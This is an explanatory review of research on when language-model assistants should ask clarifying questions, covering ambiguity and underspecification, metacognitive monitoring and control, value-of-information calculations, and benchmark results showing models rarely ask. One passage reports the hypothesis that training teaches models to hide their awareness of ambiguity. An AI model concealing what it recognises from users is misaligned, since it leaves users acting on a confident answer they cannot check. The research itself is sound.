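# Whether Language Models Know When to Ask: Clarifying Questions and Self-Knowledge

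## What it means for a model to know that it should ask

Many requests to a chat assistant built on a language model leave out information that the assistant needs to give the right reply. The assistant can then guess, search for the information, decline, or ask the user a clarifying question to find out what they mean or what the request left out. Researchers who study whether models ask such questions at the right time have borrowed many ideas from the psychology of memory and learning.

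Suppose an office assistant is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, and can read a calendar and reserve rooms. An employee types "book the usual room for the meeting". If the employee has two meetings tomorrow, the request is ambiguous because "the meeting" could reasonably mean either one. If there is only one meeting, the request may still be underspecified, because the booking tool requires a length and nobody has said how long the meeting will last. The employee may also have said everything a colleague would need, while the assistant doesn't know which room the team usually takes. This is a lack of knowledge, which the assistant could fix by checking the booking records instead of asking the employee.

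The remaining two cases are different. In the first, the organiser may have cancelled the meeting this morning, so the request rests on a false assumption. In the second, everything in the request is clear and true, but the usual room seats six and fourteen people have accepted the invitation. The booking would go through, but the meeting would still fail because the request does not serve the goal behind it.

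### Telling the gaps apart

Ambiguity and underspecification are easy to treat as the same thing. *LHAW* (2026), which studies agents on long tasks, lists both as types of ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them: a request is ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the user is posing, and underspecified if the problem is clear but information needed to solve it is missing.

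They also define underspecification exactly. A task consists of a set of variables, the rules that connect them, the values already given and one target variable whose value the user wants. The target is known if it has the same value in every complete set of values that fits the rules and the given values. Otherwise, the task is underspecified. In their example, the only clue to a hidden animal is that it can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Three further facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers) are enough to identify any of the four, so the degree of underspecification, written *k*, is 3. A questioner may need fewer, because learning that the animal has gills is enough to identify it as the shark.

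The same paper explains why a missing detail is harder to notice than a double meaning. The wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, but nothing in the wording shows that a detail is missing. The user can rarely tell what information the model lacks. If the user doesn't say how long the meeting should be, an assistant can enter one hour and reply with full confidence.

The line between an ambiguous question and one with a missing detail is not always sharp. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) classifies "Who was the president?" as ambiguous because the answer depends on the year, but the year could equally be called a missing detail. The label matters little in such a case, since the model would ask the user the same question either way.

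A clarifying question is more useful when a model is unsure what the user means than when it is unsure of the answer. A user can say which meeting they had in mind, but a user who asks a factual question usually cannot supply the fact. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two kinds of uncertainty interact, using the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The paper calls the set of all correct answers *W*. This set depends only on the question, which is ambiguous when *W* has more than one member. A second set, *M*, contains the members of *W* that a particular model can produce. A model that knows only the 2016 film has one answer in *M*, and on the paper's account it has no other reading it could usefully act on.

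That last step goes a little too far, because *M* counts answers, not readings. A model may have the information that both films exist but lack the name of the 1967 actor. *M* would then contain only one answer, but asking which film the user means would still be worthwhile. The model could answer if the user meant the other film, and would have a reason to search or admit that it does not know if the user meant the 1967 one. Settling the meaning does not supply a missing fact, so *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lets a model either ask or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer, or saying that the question has no answer as it stands.

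A false assumption calls for a different response. *Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) divides a question into its focus, the information sought, and its presuppositions, the statements it takes for granted. "What is the appropriate statistic to perform in the experiment?" presupposes that there was an experiment. The paper also lists nine conditions for a genuine information-seeking question, one of which is that the questioner believes the presuppositions. So an assistant that asks "how long is the meeting?" has already accepted that the meeting will take place. If the organiser has cancelled it, an otherwise good clarifying question does not correct the mistake. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A fitting response refuses, or points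 out the mistaken assumption and perhaps answers a corrected question.

False assumptions also fit poorly into a scheme that separates gaps about the world from gaps about the instruction. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a paper on robots that answer questions about their surroundings, attributes false assumptions to both kinds of gap.

The case of the room that is too small fits existing classification schemes least well. *RefusalBench* (2025) separates ambiguity, missing information, false premises and other defects such as contradictory facts, all of which are problems with the information. In the small-room case, the doubt is about the frame (what the request takes for granted, including its goal), and nothing is wrong with the information.

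### Monitoring and control

To ask at the right moment, a model has to assess what it knows and then act on that assessment. Psychologists study both abilities in people as metacognition, which Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. Several recent papers on language models adopt the framework that Nelson and Narens (1990) developed in *Metamemory* to explain how people study and remember.

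Nelson and Narens divide thinking into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as learning a list of words, and the meta-level contains a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the reverse flow, which starts, continues or stops an activity at the object-level. For example, a student preparing for an exam is monitoring when she judges how well she has learned an item. She compares that judgment with the mastery she thinks the exam will require, and exercises control when she studies the item further or moves on.

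Control produces no information about the object-level, just as speaking into a telephone tells the speaker nothing about the other end, so it needs a logically separate monitoring component. Either can exist without the other. Nelson and Narens give the example of a time traveller who can observe history but may not change it, which is monitoring without control. An assistant that asks "are you sure?" before every booking, whether or not the request is clear, would show control without monitoring.

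Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, turns the distinction into a test that needs no access to a model's inner workings. After the model answers a question, the test offers it the choice of keeping or withdrawing the answer. The measure is the rate of withdrawal among wrong answers minus the rate among right ones:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A clearly positive Δ means the decisions track correctness, while a Δ near zero means the model follows a blanket policy. Cacioli treats a model that keeps nearly everything as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would behave the same way. The test can show that monitoring and control are working together, but it can't show which is missing when they aren't.

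Nelson and Narens also treat people's reports about their own minds as data to explain. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through the telescope, but a student of optics examines the telescope itself to find out where it is accurate and where it distorts. Nelson and Narens take the latter approach to introspection. The same caution suits a model that prints "I am not sure which room you mean". Researchers need to measure whether this output occurs when the request has a real gap.

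Writers on language models have been less careful with the vocabulary. In their review of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no clear definition of metacognition for models. Authors often use the word for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Others use it for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, or for its ability to change strategy. Cacioli makes the same complaint about borrowed terms.

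A behavioural definition of "know" is enough for the question of when a model should ask. Koriat (2000) defines monitoring in people as the *subjective* assessment of one's own knowledge, but the word "subjective" can be dropped for models. A model monitors to the extent that some measurable signal from it varies with whether it has what it needs, and it exercises control to the extent that it asks, checks, abstains or changes method in line with that signal. Used this way, "know" and "notice" do not imply that a model is conscious.

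Separating monitoring from control also has practical uses. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a system in which a model assesses itself before it tries a problem and after each attempt. The surrounding program then applies a separate rule to these assessments to decide whether to stop, retry or combine several attempts.

### Five steps that can fail separately

Asking a useful question involves several acts of monitoring and control, which can be split into five steps: noticing a gap, judging whether one can close it alone, deciding to ask, choosing the question, and using the reply. In educational psychology, Nelson-Le Gall proposed a similar five-step model of help-seeking in 1981. According to a summary from EdTech Books, a publisher of open textbooks, learners first become aware that they need help, then decide to seek it, and only afterwards identify possible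 helpers and work out how to get their help.

In the office example, the assistant may not notice that the employee has two meetings. If it does, it still has to judge whether the calendar shows which one needs a room, perhaps because the other already has one. Asking wastes the employee's time if the calendar has the answer, but an assistant that wrongly relies on the calendar books a room for the wrong meeting.

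After noticing that a question is ambiguous, a model must still decide whether to ask about it. Su and Cardie study this difference by asking models directly whether a question is ambiguous and, separately, observing what they do when simply given the question.

*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes failures at different points in the sequence of noticing a gap, deciding to ask, and choosing a question. An agent told to "clean up" a dataset may delete every row with a missing value without acknowledging that the phrase could mean something else. We can't tell from this behavior whether it failed to notice the gap or noticed it and went ahead anyway. Another agent says it will assume the data is sorted, so it identifies the gap but doesn't ask about it. A third notices the gap and decides to ask, but its question, "Can you provide more details?", doesn't specify which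 details it needs.

After asking, a model must also use the reply correctly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) separates the clarification policy, which is the choice between asking and answering, from the ability to produce the right answer once the user has responded. An assistant could learn that the employee means the budget meeting and still reserve the room for the wrong hour. When several details are missing, the model repeats these steps and must also judge when it has enough information. Huang and colleagues therefore record whether the information a model has gathered determines the answer. They score the answer itself separately, since a model can guess correctly without enough information or answer incorrectly despite having it.

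People also fail at several of these points. According to Graesser and Person, students ask few questions in class because they have trouble identifying what they do not know, lose status when they ask a bad question, and have had few good examples of questioning to learn from. The first and third barriers apply fairly directly to models. A model has no status to lose, but its training may penalize asking in another way.

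### How training may discourage questions

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This pretraining gives it command of language and a great deal of information, but no particular disposition to help anyone. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with suitable responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then generates responses, and training adjusts it toward those that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

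Models may fail to ask clarifying questions because the annotators who compare responses don't see the benefit of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that in the standard procedure annotators rank candidates for the next turn only. The benefit of a clarifying question comes a turn or more later, when the user has replied and the model gives a better answer. The question looks unfinished next to a complete answer that assumes one reading of the request. If annotators prefer the complete answer, the reward model learns their preference, and the language model learns to assume a reading instead of asking.

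The paper presents this explanation as speculation. Su and Cardie similarly argue that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it earns no reward, but they do not test the cause either. The explanation is plausible. If it is correct, training should produce more questions where they are useful when annotators judge the finished conversation instead of the single reply.

### The kinds of evidence

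No single method covers all five steps. If a test scores only the final answer, it can't show which step failed first. Testing whether the model asks a question doesn't show whether the question helped. Each of the main lines of research addresses a narrower question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | When is a question worth its cost to the user? |
| Single-question tests | Does a model recognise a gap in one request, and does it ask? |
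| Prompting experiments | Does an instruction to ask change what an existing model does? |
| Conversations with a simulated user, a program that replies in place of a person | Do the model's questions obtain the missing information, and does the outcome improve? |
| Training experiments | Does a different reward or different examples produce better decisions about asking? |
| Measurements of confidence | Does confidence match the rate of being right (calibration), and does it separate right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity)? |
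| Studies of model internals | Does a model's internal activity carry information about a gap that its reply does not express? |
| Records of real use | How often do assistants ask outside the laboratory, and how do people respond? |
| Tests with faulty premises | Does a model challenge a false assumption or work within it? |

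## The theory of when a question is worth its cost

A clarifying question takes up the user's time and delays the result, so an assistant that always asks can be as unhelpful as one that never does. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to weigh asking against acting. The assistant assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and gives each possible outcome a number called its utility. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities. The assistant takes the action with the highest expected utility.

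*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) applied this idea to spoken dialogue. Its Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for front-desk requests at Microsoft, assigned probabilities to what a visitor wanted and to whether it had heard the visitor correctly. In one exchange, the speech recogniser garbled a rambling request about a friend on the third floor. The system's best guess, that the visitor wanted directions, had a probability of only about one half. The system asked the visitor to repeat the request because asking had a higher expected utility than acting on that guess.

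### The value of an answer

An answer is worth something only if it could change what the assistant does. If the employee's two meetings run back to back and the assistant would book the room for both anyway, it gains nothing by learning which one the employee meant.

To put a number on a question, the assistant lists the answers the user might give and works out the best action after each one. It averages the expected utilities of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the expected utility of the best action available now. The difference is the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as:

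VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here *b* is the assistant's current probabilities over what the user wants, *b_y* is those probabilities after answer *y*, and *V* is the expected utility of the best action under a given set of probabilities. If a question costs *c*, the assistant should ask it when VoI(q) is greater than *c*. If several questions meet this condition, it should ask the one with the largest VoI(q) − *c*.

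The value of information is never negative for an assistant that updates its probabilities correctly and then picks the best action, because it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done without it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof, and also shows that an assistant gains nothing by asking if its action does not depend on the answer. So for an ideal assistant, the only reason not to ask is the cost of asking.

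The expected value of perfect information is the gain from learning everything relevant before acting. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes it as the expected loss from having to decide before the true state of the world is known. No question can be worth more than this. If every question would cost more, the assistant can act without considering which one to ask.

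*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) uses "expected value of perfect information" more narrowly, to mean the expected usefulness of the answer to one particular question. Its example is a forum post asking for help with environment variables on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the poster can answer it and the answer probably matters. Asking for the make of the wifi card is worse because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether the poster has one exact version on one exact type of processor is also worse, because a "no" would rule out only that combination.

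Their formula multiplies the probability of each answer by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, and sums the results. It does not subtract the value of acting now. Omitting that value doesn't change the ranking, since it is the same for every question about a given post, but it means the score alone isn't enough to decide whether to ask at all.

### Information gain can favour a different question

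Many systems choose questions by a simpler measure, which needs probabilities but no utilities. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is zero when one possibility is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

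Suppose the office assistant is unsure about two things. It thinks rows of chairs and a circle are equally likely to be right, and the wrong layout would lose 0.1 units of utility. It is 90% sure which meeting the employee means, but booking for the wrong one would lose 2 units. Asking about the chairs gains a full bit of information, while asking about the meeting gains only 0.47 bits. But asking about the chairs avoids an expected loss of only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while asking about the meeting avoids 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Ranking the questions by information gain therefore puts the chairs first, even though the question about the meeting has a higher value of information. If asking a question lowers utility by 0.1, only the one about the meeting is worth asking.

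Information gain is a special case of the value of information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the two coincide if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant assigns to the user's true intent. That reward depends on how sure the assistant is of the true intent, regardless of what it does next.

They also compared value of information with information gain on ambiguous factual questions, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and a second model to grade the answers from 0 to 1. Answering immediately scored 0.49. Using value of information raised the score to 0.55, with 5.6 questions per conversation. Using information gain never scored above 0.54, and at its largest budget it led to 9.1 questions. The difference in correctness is small, so the practical advantage of value of information is mostly that the user has fewer questions to answer.

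A further shortcut is to pick the question whose predicted answers vary the most. *BED-LLM* (2025) shows that this matches information gain only if the user's intent determines the answer. In its counterexample, the task is to learn someone's taste in films. A question about ice cream would draw very different answers from different people, but those answers would provide almost no information about their taste in films.

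### The threshold in a simple game

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) designed a task in which the value of a question can be calculated exactly, and used it to train models to choose between asking and answering. The task draws on SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping dialogues. A customer refers to an item, for example by asking the size of "that jacket", and the assistant sees a list of the items the customer might mean. The assistant can name one, which ends the exchange, or ask about one attribute, such as the price, the brand or the position in the shop. A scripted customer replies truthfully. A right answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and each question deducts 0.1. The assistant can ask at most three questions.

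An assistant that guesses with a probability *p* of being right expects to earn:

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

If one question would settle the matter, asking it and then answering earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is better than guessing when 2p − 1 is less than 0.9, or when *p* is below 0.95. An assistant that is 90% sure should still ask, because a guess would earn 0.8. If asking subtracted 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would earn 0.5 and the threshold would fall to 0.75.

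Now suppose there are four equally likely items, and each question halves the list.

| Questions asked | Items left | Chance of being right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.8 |

The second question adds more than the first (0.9 against 0.4, after costs), and a common approximation can miss this gain. Working out every possible sequence of questions and answers usually takes too much computation, so Paek and Horvitz describe a "greedy" method that considers only the next question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also look one question ahead. If each question cost 0.6, a greedy assistant would guess immediately, with an expected reward of −0.5, because one question would raise the expected reward of its guess by only 0.5. Asking two questions would yield −0.2. With these four items, the greedy method stops too early whenever a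 question costs between 0.5 and 0.75.

Information gain does better than one-step value in a related case, where the assistant must identify one of four equally likely items. A question that separates one item from the other three and a question that splits the four evenly both leave the assistant with a 50% chance of being right on average, so they have the same one-step value. The even split has higher information gain (1 bit against 0.81) and is the better choice if the assistant can keep asking, because finding the item then takes 2 questions on average instead of 2.25. Information gain can therefore be a useful guide when more questions will follow, even though it ignores the reward.

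The average reward over many games depends only on accuracy and the number of questions:

average reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

On the 2,483 test games, an untrained model told to answer immediately was right 79.2% of the time and earned an average reward of 0.584. When made to ask exactly one question in every game, the same model was right 89.2% of the time and earned an average of 0.684. But 1,701 of the games listed only one item, so they needed no question. Skipping the question in those games would have raised the average reward to about 0.75 with no loss of accuracy.

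### When a mistake costs more

The penalty of −1 treats every mistake alike. An assistant that books the wrong room can usually cancel the booking, but one that deletes the wrong files may have no way back. If a wrong action loses *L* instead of 1, a guess earns p − (1 − p)L, and a question that settles the matter still earns 1 − c. Asking is then better when:

p < 1 − c / (1 + L)

| Loss from a wrong action | Ask below this confidence, if a question costs 0.1 | Ask below this confidence, if a question costs 0.5 |
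|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 75% |
| 9 | 99% | 95% |
| 99 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The right confidence threshold depends on the stakes of the task and the penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues tuned thresholds for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a guessing game. The best rule was to keep asking until the model was 90% confident when each question carried a penalty of 0.01, but only until it was 50% confident when the penalty was 0.1.

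They also compared tasks with different stakes. A correct guess at an animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10, with 0.05 deducted for each question in both. In the pair of games they describe, the agent that calculated the value of information stopped after eight questions about the animal, while the agent that waited for 90% confidence asked seventeen before giving the same correct answer. In the medical game, the 90% agent stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and changed its diagnosis along the way. On average, though, the value-of-information agent with GPT-4.1 asked more questions than the 90% agent even in the animal game, 11.5 against 8.5.

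People seem to follow the theory roughly. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave participants instructions that might be unclear and asked how likely they would be to act or ask. A mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet in some scenarios and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in others. Participants were more inclined to ask when mistakes were more serious, but whether there was any doubt at all had a much larger effect. They were no more likely to ask when there were three possibilities than when there were two, although in theory a question should be worth more with three.

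When the user can easily correct a mistake, the assistant needs less confidence to act without asking. Suppose the only loss from a wrong action is *k*, the effort of correcting it, after which the assistant gets it right. Guessing then earns 1 − (1 − p)k. If correcting a mistake takes no more effort than answering a question, the assistant should never ask, because the user must answer every question but correct only the wrong guesses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed their system to allow for such corrections. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was the only method they tested that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers.

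### Estimating the quantities

In a real conversation, the system has to estimate the probabilities itself. Rao and Daumé's system learned to do this from about 77,000 forum posts, each with a question that another user had asked and the answer it received. For a new post, the system found the ten most similar posts and used their questions as candidates and their answers as possible replies. One neural network estimated how well each reply fitted each question, and another estimated how useful the reply would be. To train the second network, Rao and Daumé labelled the question and answer that actually followed a post as useful and the nine alternatives as not useful.

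Labeling one question as the best is imprecise, because another may be just as good. When pairs of experts each chose the best question for each of 500 posts, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But one expert's best question was usually acceptable to the other. Ranking questions precisely may therefore matter less than avoiding useless ones.

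A language model can simulate the user instead. Dong and colleagues prompt a model to estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, predict the user's reply to each candidate question, and re-estimate the probabilities given each predicted reply. These estimates supply every term in the formula for the value of information except the utilities and the cost of asking, which the designer sets.

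Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, use simulation more simply, in a method called INTENT-SIM. It aims to find requests where the model is unsure what the user means, not ones where it lacks a fact. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question.
2. The same model then plays the user and writes ten replies to that question, with some randomness so that the replies can differ.
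3. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing.
4. The share of replies in each group serves as the probability of that intention, and the entropy of those shares is the request's score.
5. The system ranks all requests by score and asks about only the highest 10, 20 or 30%.

For the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards she had won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. For "There, on the trunk", which the model had to translate into French, 60% meant the back of a car and 40% meant a storage chest, which gives 0.97 bits. If the model can ask only a limited number of questions, it should therefore ask about the translation first.

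Zhang and Choi tested the method on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, which are now several generations old. When a method chose to ask, the model received a ready-made question and the answer that matched the user's intention, so the experiment measured only the choice of when to ask.

The main measure was the probability that a request that would benefit from clarification ranks above one that would not, so 0.5 is no better than random. INTENT-SIM scored highest in four of six combinations of model and task, and its lead was statistically significant in three. The scores were modest, between 0.50 and 0.63. For GPT-3 on question answering, asking clarifying questions on 30% of the requests gave 49% of the improvement available from asking on all of them, compared with 30% if the requests were chosen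 at random. But choosing requests by the spread of the model's sampled answers, without a simulated user, also gave 49%.

Such a score is likely to miss some useful questions and allow some useless ones, for two reasons. First, it measures only spread, so it gives a harmless doubt the same weight as a dangerous one. Second, if the model's question is irrelevant, the simulated replies may vary for reasons unrelated to the request, as in the ice cream example.

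With a fixed budget, though, the system only needs to rank requests correctly, so its probabilities don't have to be accurate. But under a 20% budget, it asks a clarifying question on 20% of requests even if every request is clear.

### What the calculation needs

Using a confidence threshold to decide when to ask requires accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking of cases by confidence. Suppose an assistant in the shopping game is 97% confident but is right only 80% of the time at that confidence. It guesses because it expects to earn 0.94, more than the 0.9 it would earn by asking, but guessing earns only 0.6 on average. High stakes demand even more accuracy, because the assistant then has to tell 99% from 99.9%. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnoses, where mistakes carried a larger penalty.

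Their results at high costs suggest that such errors matter. When each question cost 0.2, the value-of-information agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than an agent that never asked. With correct probabilities, this should not happen on average, because the agent asks only when it expects to gain more than the question costs. The agent probably overestimated what the answers would be worth.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* points out that the standard calculation also assumes one precise set of probabilities. An assistant may only be able to estimate its chance of being right as between 90% and 98%. In the shopping game, the value of a question that removes the uncertainty is then between 0.04 and 0.2. The cost of 0.1 falls inside that range, so the rule doesn't settle whether to ask.

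Designers usually choose the cost of a question rather than measure it. Khebour and Krishnaswamy set it at 0.1. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, but note that the real burden on a user is hard to model. A fifth question in a row may well annoy people more than the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead let the user set a limit on how many words they are willing to read and write, and assign a cost only to messages that exceed it. This limit is easier for a user to state, but a short question then has no cost even when it interrupts urgent work.

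Finally, the probabilities must cover every reading of the request. Khebour and Krishnaswamy supply the full list of items, and acknowledge that this makes the decision easier than if the system had to find the candidates itself. In their game, a list with one item also shows that no question is needed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model propose five readings itself. This is closer to real use, but the five may not include the right one. If the office assistant lists only the employee's two meetings, it gives no probability to the meeting having been cancelled, so asking about that appears to have no value.

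## Single-question tests of whether models recognise ambiguity and ask

A model can judge whether a clarifying question is worth asking only if it has some uncertainty about what the user wants. The simplest way to test for that uncertainty is to give the model one question at a time, with no further conversation. Researchers collect questions, label each as ambiguous or clear, and score the model in one of two ways. In a judgment test, they ask the model whether the question is ambiguous and compare its answer with the label. In a behaviour test, they ask the question as a user would and record whether the model answers, declines or asks for clarification. Some studies run both tests on the same questions to see whether a model that can spot an ambiguity when told to look for one also asks about it.

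Judgment tests can also be one stage of a longer experiment. Before any conversation starts, Huang and colleagues ask a model to state how much information a problem lacks and which facts would supply it, so a failure at this stage can't come from poor handling of the conversation.

### Where the labels come from

Many of these tests use questions from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). Its 14,042 questions came from people's Google queries, and paid annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each one. When annotators found several answers, they rewrote the question once for each answer, so that each version had only one. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" looks clear but is ambiguous, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. More than half of the questions in the development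 and test sets had more than one answer.

The label therefore depends partly on how hard the annotators looked. In the training set, where one annotator handled each question, 47% of questions had several answers, compared with 51% in the development set, where two annotators and a checker worked on each question. Many ambiguities also became apparent only after a search, so a model that is shown only the question may have to notice something the wording doesn't reveal.

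Min and colleagues wanted systems to list every answer to an ambiguous question, each with a version of the question rewritten to fit that answer, without asking the user anything. Their baseline systems are long obsolete, but researchers still use the questions and labels.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested recognition more broadly, with about 12,000 items in eight categories, including words with two meanings, missing times and places, and invented animals and plants that no model could know. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) judged 54% of the test items correctly, averaged over four styles of prompt, hardly better than guessing. Four smaller open models did worse and tended to call most questions ambiguous. Human graders found about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful.

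Later models have made these scores out of date. The tendency to see ambiguity everywhere lasted longer, and it complicates the best-known recent result.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 labelled ambiguous in the dataset and 425 labelled clear. They tested ten models in three settings. In the first, they checked each model's answers against the dataset. In the second, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, a separate model, GPT-5-nano, recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. They ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

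Nine of the ten models correctly labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions instead, the models nearly always did. None asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and seven asked on fewer than 1%. The table gives results for five of the models, tested without passages. Its fourth column, balanced accuracy, is calculated from the paper's figures.

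| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Ambiguous questions on which it asked | Clear questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 53.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 54.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
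| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 50.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The ten models date from 2023 to early 2025. The paper also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, but reports only how accurately they answered.

The low rates of asking are convincing as a general pattern, with some reservations. The instruction to answer may itself have discouraged questions. GPT-5-nano also had no category for answers that cover both readings, so a reply that gives the dates of both the London premiere and the cinema release counts as a direct answer, even though it deals with the ambiguity, perhaps better than a question would. The labels are also somewhat inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions, GPT-5-nano found an answer in 99.5% of responses and no refusals or clarifying questions, yet marked only 93.4% as plain answers. With inconsistencies of that size, the difference between asking 2%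 of the time and asking 5% may mean little.

Retrieved passages made asking rarer still, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet asking for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions instead of 2.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. If a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a passage about the 2016 film gives an actor's name, but it can't show which film the user had in mind. The passages did help with missing knowledge, and average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%.

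The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a second reason. The share of clear questions on which it asked for clarification fell from 5.4% without passages to 0.5% with them. These questions had only one meaning, so the model was probably asking because it lacked the answer, which the passages then supplied. On ambiguous questions the rate fell less steeply, from 4.9% to 2.4%, so with passages a larger share of its clarifying questions were about real ambiguities.

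### How much the models recognised

Su and Cardie conclude that models know about ambiguity but don't show it. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. A model that called every question ambiguous would be right about all 575 ambiguous ones, and several models leaned that way. They note this bias, but their conclusion gives it too little weight.

Balanced accuracy corrects for it by averaging a model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones. Guessing scores 50%, and so does giving the same verdict every time. For GPT-4.1 the calculation is:

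(75.5 + 48.2) / 2 = 61.9%

GPT-4.1 could tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones to some extent. Qwen2.5-14B could hardly do so, although it labelled 70% of the ambiguous questions correctly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed mainly in how readily they called a question ambiguous. GPT-4 flagged 15% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4o flagged 80%, but their balanced accuracies were similar, at 54.6% and 59.2%.

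The prompt may have encouraged the models to call questions ambiguous. Its definition of an ambiguous question includes any that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which fits many ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 even called 52% of the rewrites ambiguous, although annotators had written them to have a single answer.

Passages raised the balanced accuracy of nine of the ten models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose to 67.2%. Su and Cardie argue that the passages mostly pushed models toward answering "unambiguous". But such a push should make a model near chance lose about as much accuracy on ambiguous questions as it gains on clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 23 points on clear questions and lost only 5 on ambiguous ones, so it seems to have drawn some information from the text.

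If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, then without passages it would have asked about 434 of the ambiguous questions and 220 of the clear ones. A third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. Ambiguity is probably more common in this sample than in most everyday requests. If only one request in ten were ambiguous and the model judged them equally well, 86% of its clarifying questions would be about clear requests. Not asking may therefore be sensible in some cases, because a weak suspicion of ambiguity doesn't justify a question when mistakes do little harm, as is usual with trivia.

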